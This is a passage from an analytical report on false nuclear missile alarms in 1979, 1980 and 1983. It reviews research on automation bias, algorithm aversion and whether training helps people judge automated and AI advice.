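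According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes and says the test data ran for only three. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), by the National Security Archive, a private institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD had meanwhile sent up ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. No nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert, according to Brown.

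The crew apparently did not know that test data could reach the live display, and afterwards nobody could explain how it had. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the scenario was part of a test of new computers and moved "inexplicably" into the warning display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that a review board could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. According to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Odom forwarded Brown's explanation with a memo, on which the deputy national security adviser wrote that it was impossible to figure out what had happened.

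Brown responded by banning any connection between the test computer and the live system unless everyone concerned had advance warning. The Air Force also built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The new procedures proved useful before the centre opened. On 6 March 1980 an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test and sent simulated data out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that all the users had received 72 hours' notice, override lights were on in NORAD's command post, and an open voice line connected the centres. Everyone recognised the error immediately. The crews most needed to know that a test was running, and they had been briefed on it. Such briefings also carry a risk, because a crew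 that expects test data may take the start of a real attack for part of the test.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but no one called a conference. Podvig (2023) infers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that officers took it for a rare random failure.

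His reconstruction of 3 June draws on several declassified accounts, which disagree by a minute or so in places.

| Washington time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
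| 2:29 | SAC's display clears. The crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest level. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
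| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its own alert a minute later. |

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated, learned from interviews how the crews had done so, as described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, listed 220 missiles as having already landed.

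The alert lasted more than half an hour, partly because NORAD could not see what it was sending. It could truthfully tell SAC that its sensors had found nothing, but it could not explain the figures on SAC's screen. SAC received radar data on land-based missiles only after NORAD had processed them. Procedures also prolonged the alert. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, and the events support him, since NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier and the higher conference itself led to an aircraft taking off. In his view, the officers' checklists had no step for a display that nobody trusted, and the officers did not feel free to improvise one.

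On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault returned. SAC's display showed about 2,000 missiles, and within two minutes SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, three days after a nearly identical error. NORAD said in less than four minutes that there was no attack, and the conference closed soon after, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's reaction to both alarms as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and commanders can call the crews back. That defence is reasonable for the first two minutes on 3 June, but it hardly justifies staying on alert for those last 13 minutes on 6 June.

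Most of the remedies changed equipment or rules. NORAD stopped using the attack format for line checks, added error checks, and gave its command post a display of its outgoing messages. A paper attached to Brzezinski (1980), *Missile Warning Incident*, describes a permanent secure telephone connection between the centres. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, SAC would wait for a NORAD confidence rating or for direct data from satellites or radar (NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, National Security Archive). The Air Force thus required a comparison that good officers were already making. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers' training gave them the right balance between checklists and judgement, but none of their recommendations dealt with training.

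In 1985, after the repairs, GAO found that false events were still occurring and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. The chip may not fully explain the 1980 false alarms, because twos in place of zeros can't produce a display of 9,000 missiles, or of six, which is what the Pentagon saw on 6 June.

### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites. It was a tense time, with the United States planning to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe and a NATO exercise approaching (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellites reported one missile on its way from the United States, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The software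 gave the warning its highest level of confidence, but Petrov told his superiors that it was false. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds for a launch.

Petrov gave this reason for judging the alarm false: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes him and adds that he had heard many times that an attack would be massive. This was official doctrine, and any officer on the shift would have heard it.

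Petrov's other reason came from his own work on the system. He was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's software and regularly took 12-hour shifts at the console. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Because Petrov was one of the people responsible for it, he knew weaknesses that an ordinary duty officer would not.

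Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radars showed nothing unusual, but those radars would have detected incoming missiles minutes later than the satellites, so the lack of radar detections meant little until then. No published log gives the times in the way NORAD's papers do, so it is unclear how long Petrov took to decide, or whether the radars helped him decide or only confirmed afterwards that he was right.

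The aftermath is also poorly documented. Daily Kos, a political blog and a weak source for a technical point, reports that engineers changed the software to filter out such reflections. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) reports that Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook and that the authorities did not publicise the incident. None of these accounts mentions Soviet instructors using the case to train other crews.

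### What came from training

None of the documents describes a syllabus, so the origin of the operators' knowledge is partly a matter of inference.

| Knowledge | Where operators probably got it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine fails | Petrov's software job; at NORAD, experience of occasional faults | A strong reason for doubt in 1983, almost nothing in 1979 |
| What a real attack would look like | Instruction and exercises | Misleading in 1979, helpful in 1980 and 1983 |
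| What other sensors report | Separate displays and links, and constant practice in comparing them | Decisive in 1979 and 1980, little at first in 1983 |

American crews had much practice with ambiguous sensor data. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, or about seven a day, and another 147 on possible threats to North America. All the routine conferences began because a sensor had detected something physical or someone had repositioned it. This practice taught crews to question sensor data, but gave them hardly any experience of computers downstream of the sensors generating false warnings of an attack, as happened in both NORAD cases. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that equipment faults sent out false information two or three times a year, but the command kept no records of these faults before June 1980, so its instructors probably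 had few examples to teach from.

Petrov's knowledge of the software would be easier to teach than his temperament. A course could tell every duty officer what the developers know about a system's weak points, including its unfinished parts. Kania (2018) similarly argues in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that users of military AI may need a better technical understanding of how the algorithms are likely to fail.

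### The sceptical operator

Kania also repeats the usual lesson of 1983, that only Petrov's willingness to question the system averted catastrophe and that a more trusting officer in his place could have meant worldwide nuclear war. That may overstate his part. The alarm went up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command levels would have assessed it. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A warning from satellites alone could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command that readied the forces. Petrov could not be sure that his superiors would catch the error, and reporting the alarm as false took courage, but several other people would also have had to be wrong before anyone launched a missile.

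The American cases fit the lesson even less well. In 1979 no lone sceptic stood out, and the alarm ended because several centres had sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. In June 1980 almost everyone doubted the warning within minutes, but the alert continued. Doubt was useful only when an officer had something to check the warning against and the authority to act on the result.

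Petrov's rule about five missiles would also have failed at NORAD. The display there showed 1,400 missiles in November 1979, by the National Security Archive's count, so an officer who judged alarms by their size would have believed it. A crew trained to dismiss small attacks could also have dismissed a real attack that began with only a few missiles, perhaps aimed at the political leadership and the central control systems. Soviet leaders feared a strike on those targets, and the National Security Archive describes the semi-automatic Perimeter launch system largely as a response to that fear.

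Some alarms are caused by real missiles, and scepticism cannot resolve those. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers resolved the question in five minutes, once they could see that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, according to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive. Five months earlier, a radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, but it had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The rules called for a conference that would have included the secretary of defense. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the duty officers considered it but held off. They were right, but if the missile had been real, their hesitation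 would have used up part of the four or five minutes that remained. Odom, who was on a lower-level call, had wondered how to use that time, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022).

These incidents are too few to show how often scepticism is the right response, and attacks are so rare that almost anyone who doubted a warning would have been right. The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Sources disagree even about the date of the famous 3 a.m. call in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were incoming. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates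 it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that alarm better.

Officials drew very different conclusions from the same false alarms. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Brown's assurance went well beyond the evidence, because all the alarms he could draw on happened in peacetime and the sensors had contradicted the false displays.

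Hart and Goldwater were more worried about the opposite error, missing a real attack. They noticed an air of confusion after the crews had established that the 3 June data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a run of stray and erroneous data. An exercise could test this by hiding a simulated attack behind a series of obvious faults. Their report's long list of completed and planned repairs includes no such exercise.

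## Why do people rely too much or too little on algorithms?

The NORAD crews of 1979 and 1980 doubted their displays because working sensors contradicted them. Usually nothing obvious contradicts a tool, so its user has to decide how hard to look for a reason to doubt it. People make this decision many times a day, mostly without noticing, and over-reliance usually results from it. Under-reliance more often starts with a visible error.

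*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak from a strong form of over-reliance. People with the weak form follow the tool without checking easily available contrary evidence, while people with the strong form know about that evidence and follow the tool anyway. In June 1980, when SAC's display showed 200 missiles, an officer with the weak form would have believed it without asking what the sensors had detected. An officer with the strong form would have believed it even after learning that the sensors had detected nothing. Requiring people to check the evidence may correct the weak form, but it does little for the strong form because those people already know what the evidence shows.

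### Attention, effort and authority

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch them all. The manual tasks go wrong as soon as the operator neglects them, but the task handled by a program is fine whenever the operator looks at it. The operator therefore checks the program less and less often, and is looking at something else when it finally fails. The paper reports complacency where people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention.

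Attention can't fully explain why people rely too much or too little on algorithms. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It also cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people who had only one task and tied it to mental load more than to the number of tasks. In one of the 35 experiments, 40 people did a tracking task while monitoring an alarm system that was right 70% of the time. They monitored the system effectively even under heavy load, but those in the high-risk condition trusted it more than its reliability warranted.

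Checking a recommendation also takes effort, because people have to find the data behind it, work through them and compare the result with what the tool recommended. According to Lyell and Coiera, the harder this is, the more likely people are to trust the tool too much. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. People who checked more thoroughly made better decisions, but they checked less when the dashboard reduced each candidate to a single matching score. The single score did not make their decisions measurably worse. Still, a warning display that merges many sensors into one picture with one label probably discourages checking in the same way.

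Explanations are supposed to make an algorithm's advice easier to check, and sometimes they do, but people often accept the explanation instead of checking. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps showed which parts of a mammogram had led to the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A highlighted stretch of a missile track could mislead a warning crew in the same way.

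The strong form of the bias needs another explanation, and the usual one is authority. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Romeo and Conti report a trust game in which 319 players had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner. The players saw the partner's past decisions and received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. They relied more on the advice labelled AI, even when it contradicted the partner's past decisions.

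A tool's answer has more influence when it comes first. People who see it before forming their own view tend to look for evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. In experiments with radiologists and cardiologists, giving the AI's answer first improved diagnoses overall but made its wrong answers harder for the doctors to reject. Asking the doctors to judge first caused other problems. Some stuck to their first judgement when the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them. Missile warning crews can hardly judge first, because software has already sorted and labelled the data before they see it.

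Another explanation is that people treat the tool like a colleague. In a group, people often work less hard than they would alone, because they expect others to do part of the work and feel less responsible for the result. Someone who thinks of the software as a team member may leave part of the monitoring to it. Two officers and a program then provide fewer than three independent checks, since each relies on the others. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If feeling less responsible were the main problem, reminding people of their responsibility should make them check more, but in the job-candidate experiment it had no significant effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists accountability among the factors that appear to change the size of the bias. A reminder in an experiment is also much weaker than the accountability of an officer who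 could lose a command.

### Why a more accurate tool can get less scrutiny

Both attention and effort depend on how often checking turns something up. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, makes the connection clear. Checking is worthwhile when

chance the advice is wrong × chance a check catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and an ordinary error wastes 20 minutes of someone's work. The table compares two tools under these invented figures. Each user consults the tool 20 times a day and checks it every time.

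| | Wrong once in 5 uses | Wrong once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a check saves | 3.2 minutes | about 1 second |
| Time a check costs | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Checks needed to catch one error | about 6 | 1,250 |
| How often the user catches an error | about three times a day | about once in two months |

The first user sees every morning that checking is worth the time. The second spends about 21 hours on checks to catch one error, which saves 20 minutes. If all errors were ordinary, it would be sensible for the second user to stop checking.

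Suppose one in a thousand of the second tool's errors is a catastrophe, such as a false report of an attack that reaches the president at a bad moment. That is one in a million uses, or about one in 137 years at this console. Including the catastrophe in the average loss reverses the result. Checking every time is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be worse than wasting about ten years of one person's working time, as a mistaken nuclear launch would be. But operators at the console will never learn this from experience, because in the cases they see, checking really won't be worth the time.

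Experiments point the same way. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. But the arithmetic suggests that failing to check is partly a reasonable response to what the job rewards, in which case training has to work against the crew's own experience.

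The more accurate tool may still be the better one to have. If its user never checks it, 0.1% of uses end in an error. The poor tool is wrong in 20% of uses, and a user who always checks it still misses a fifth of those errors, so 4% of uses end in an error. The paradox is that the better tool's few errors all go uncaught. That is acceptable when errors are small, but not when the rare errors include the worst ones.

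The rule also shows why telling people to stay vigilant is poor advice. Nobody can stay alert through 1,250 checks to find one error, and nobody needs to if they can tell which outputs matter. A crew could accept routine labels and always check any output that would start a conference or move forces. The figures also change in a crisis. The potential loss rises, and the tool is more likely to be wrong because conditions differ from those it learned from, but the delay from checking also does more harm. Crews have to decide before the alarm what to check, because during it they would have to estimate all these quantities at once.

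Errors of omission are harder to fit into such a plan. A wrong alert gives the crew something to examine, but a missed launch produces no alert. Romeo and Conti cite visual search experiments in which people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed a target than that it had reported one wrongly. To guard against misses, a crew would need to check the unfiltered data on a schedule.

### How one visible error leads to rejection

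Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people avoided algorithms once they had seen them err. Romeo and Conti likewise note that failures, particularly the first one, can damage trust badly. People seem to expect a machine to be either right or broken, so they take one mistake as evidence about all its answers, whereas they excuse a colleague's mistake as a bad day. This is partly reasonable, since a program often repeats the same error when given the same input.

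The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In an experiment with 116 people, those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. People who knew the subject were especially sensitive to the order, and a bad first impression could leave them with a lasting distrust. Explanations made participants more confident but didn't remove the effect. The order of lessons in a course may therefore affect how much officers trust a tool, even if every course covers the same strengths and weaknesses.

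Aversion can also sustain itself. People who over-trust a tool keep using it, so its next serious error may correct them, but people who have stopped using it no longer see when it is right. In missile warning, nearly all the errors that crews see are false tracks, because these appear on the screen and someone has to deal with them. Setting the software to miss as few launches as possible produces more false tracks, which may make crews more likely to ignore it.

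Trust and distrust may also spread from one tool to another. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 45 people worked on reconnaissance photographs with a teammate they believed was an AI but that a person controlled. From this and similar work, they conclude that people tend to carry trust learned with one AI system over to the next, but rarely assume that one colleague is as reliable as another. An officer who uses a chatbot every day may bring that experience to a track-sorting program that works differently and fails in other ways.

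### Whether professionals make the same errors

Much of the evidence comes from participants with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to workers from Amazon's online job marketplace, who earn more by working fast. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that much of the bias in the other studies arose because participants had little incentive to review the advice.

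Nuclear crews have every incentive to catch an algorithm's errors, but two medical experiments in Romeo and Conti's review suggest that even experienced professionals often miss them. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In the other, 30 doctors interpreted heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among specialists in training and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Experience helped a good deal in both experiments, yet even the most experienced groups got more than half of the cases wrong when the automated advice was wrong. Among the radiologists, experience mainly reduced errors of commission, while errors of omission were about equally common in all groups.

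Three other studies in the review found that people followed advice when it agreed with what they already thought and discounted it when it did not. None of the three found automation bias. One tested 124 police officers judging incidents, and another tested 114 people making mental health diagnoses. In a nuclear crisis, this pattern may be more dangerous than automation bias. An officer who already expects an attack would readily accept an alarm, and one who is sure that the other side is bluffing would dismiss it, yet both would seem to be exercising independent judgement. The officer's prior belief would then enter the assessment twice, once as the base rate and again in how far the officer trusts the sensor.

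### When a little knowledge goes with more reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives reason to be cautious about relying on AI education to correct people's misjudgments of tools. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed some 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

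Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised five times, with no time limit, and learned each time whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and the suggestion was either right or wrong. In each round, Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned one of these eight kinds of advice, or none, and recorded whether people switched.

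People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often in harder rounds and when the source was well tested. They trusted a well-tested human most, but preferred a half-tested algorithm to a half-tested human. People who were better at the task relied less on advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on the AI's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Information about testing mattered little to people who distrusted AI in general, so good test results may not persuade an officer who shares that distrust.

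Horowitz and Kahn measured people's AI background with an index that gave familiarity and experience a weight of two-fifths each and knowledge one-fifth. The table gives the estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
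| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with superficial knowledge overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about as much as they should.

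The numbers support a more modest conclusion. The switching rate doesn't measure over-reliance, because it counts people who abandoned a wrong answer for a right one together with people who did the opposite. The least and most knowledgeable people on the combined index switched at similar rates, so the rates alone can't show that the first group is averse to AI and the second well calibrated. The 16% rate for the most knowledgeable is also an extrapolation. The published coefficients give 16% for an index score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the coefficients give roughly 19%. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so very few people are at the upper end of the knowledge measure.

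Another result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice, and measured how often those who changed their answer after the algorithm's advice changed it for the better. This rose with AI background from about 50%, no better than chance, to nearly 70%. Those who knew more about AI were apparently better at telling good advice from bad.

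A two-day course could take an officer from the low end of the curve to its peak. The officer would know how a neural network learns and have watched it succeed, and would feel qualified to judge a tool without knowing where it fails. It would be prudent to spend much of a short course on the particular tool's failures and to end with a test that shows participants what they still get wrong.

But the survey does not prove that short courses do harm, because it compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people as they learned. People who read about AI may do so because they already like it, and in this sample those with more background did trust AI more. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for attitudes, but only as far as their questions measured them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, attitudes predicted success better than demographic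 factors did. Most of the index also reflects exposure to AI through news, friends and everyday use, which is very different from a lesson on error rates. To find out what a course does, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, then measure separately how they respond to right and wrong advice. Military education might also shift the whole curve, since the West Point cadets to whom Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task seemed better calibrated than comparable civilians.

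### What officers say about trusting AI

Members of the public identifying aircraft are a rough stand-in for senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals, in October 2023. He received nearly a hundred usable responses, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, and they do not represent the wider force. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and legal oversight. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

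Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether China or an ally had adopted the same technology made no difference. Heavy civilian casualties lowered average trust by far the most, to 0.47. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

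These officers seem unlikely to defer to any machine, and Lushenko stresses that the military will not necessarily trust AI. But younger people may differ. When he repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets at civilian universities, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

The survey is weaker evidence about nuclear staff work than its title suggests. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, but the officers rated a battlefield technology used on the ground, in the air or in space, and none of the descriptions had an AI tool advising a leader. He defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, but civilian deaths and regulation affected the ratings so much that the officers were probably also judging whether its use was acceptable. A sceptical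 officer may still use the tool. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technologies they don't trust.

People can rely on advice from an algorithm even when they rate it poorly. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice labelled AI as lower in quality but still relied on it. To find out whether a warning officer relies too much on a tool, an instructor would have to give the officer some wrong advice and see whether the officer follows it, because a questionnaire could miss the overreliance.

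## Does training reduce these errors in experiments?

Researchers have tested training by having an automated tool give wrong advice, or no alert when something had gone wrong, and counting the errors people made. The training falls into four kinds: telling people about automation bias, teaching them how the tool works and where it is weak, letting them see it fail during practice, and drilling them in checking its output against other evidence.

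To show that training works, an experiment needs an untrained comparison group, ideally chosen at random. Many studies instead train everyone and randomise only whether participants get right or wrong advice. This design measures how much wrong advice harms trained people's performance, but it can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

### Telling people about automation bias

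The best-known test comes from aviation psychology. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied their instructions. Training on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One plausible reason is that a recommendation on the screen reminds people of the lesson, but they get no such reminder when an alert is missing.

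Skitka and colleagues found that working in pairs didn't help either, since two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make each kind of error. A second officer watching the same warning display may therefore add little protection against a fault in it.

A general warning is less effective than training about the bias. In a German experiment described below, the researchers told all participants that their automated aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Of those who received only this warning, 80% overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports them if "prevented" means eliminated, but in Manzey's own experiments, both before and after that review, one kind of training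 reduced the bias.

### Teaching how the tool works

AI courses for professionals mostly teach what the tools can do, how to use them and where they go wrong. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

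Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered set and 76.1% with the altered one. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to. The scores average six cases, and both groups received the same recommendations for three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

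The 2025 trial shows that people can complete 20 hours of AI training and remain vulnerable to these errors, but it can't show whether the training helped. The researchers randomised only the advice, and there was no untrained group, which might have done worse still. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the aim as measuring how far doctors over-rely on ChatGPT, so the trial wasn't designed to test the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial with the same limitation. All 60 doctors had taken AI training, and the researchers randomised whether they could use a language model.

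In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 418 British adults to one of five introductions to an AI tool that assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One introduction contained no example assessments, and the others used confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the tool's answer. Participants then judged 15 of the tool's assessments, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

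Only the fifth introduction reliably brought people's judgements of individual assessments closer to the tool's real performance, and it did not do the same for their trust in the system as a whole. An instructor in missile warning could give a similar demonstration by slightly altering a recorded track and letting the crew watch the label change. But the benefit in the experiment was modest, since the set of 15 cases people saw explained far more of the variation in their judgements than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues also measured ratings of trust and quality, so they did not find out whether anyone would have acted on fewer wrong answers.

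Studies of school and university students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 paper it cites, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found no reduction in students' over-reliance.

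### Letting people see the tool fail

The most informative experiments come from a group of psychologists in Berlin, who used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. To check the diagnosis, participants have to click on readings such as tank levels and flow rates, each of which stays visible for only ten seconds. They also have two side tasks. The researchers can see from the clicks what each person checked before accepting the diagnosis.

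In the first of these studies, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of the aid during training. These participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis when the aid gave one. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training also reduced these errors.

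Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied errors of omission. They taught 24 engineering students to find faults by hand and introduced a diagnostic aid on another day. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected faults. For the other half, it caught all ten. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and, at the very end, gave one wrong diagnosis. The results cover 23 students, because one ignored the instructions.

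| Error in the test | Saw the aid miss faults in practice | Only heard that it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The 80% figure matters most for missile warning. After a single real miss, the students who had received only a warning did about as well as the others, so people evidently learn quickly from experiencing a failure. But a warning crew can't wait for a real missed launch to learn this, so the first miss has to happen in an exercise.

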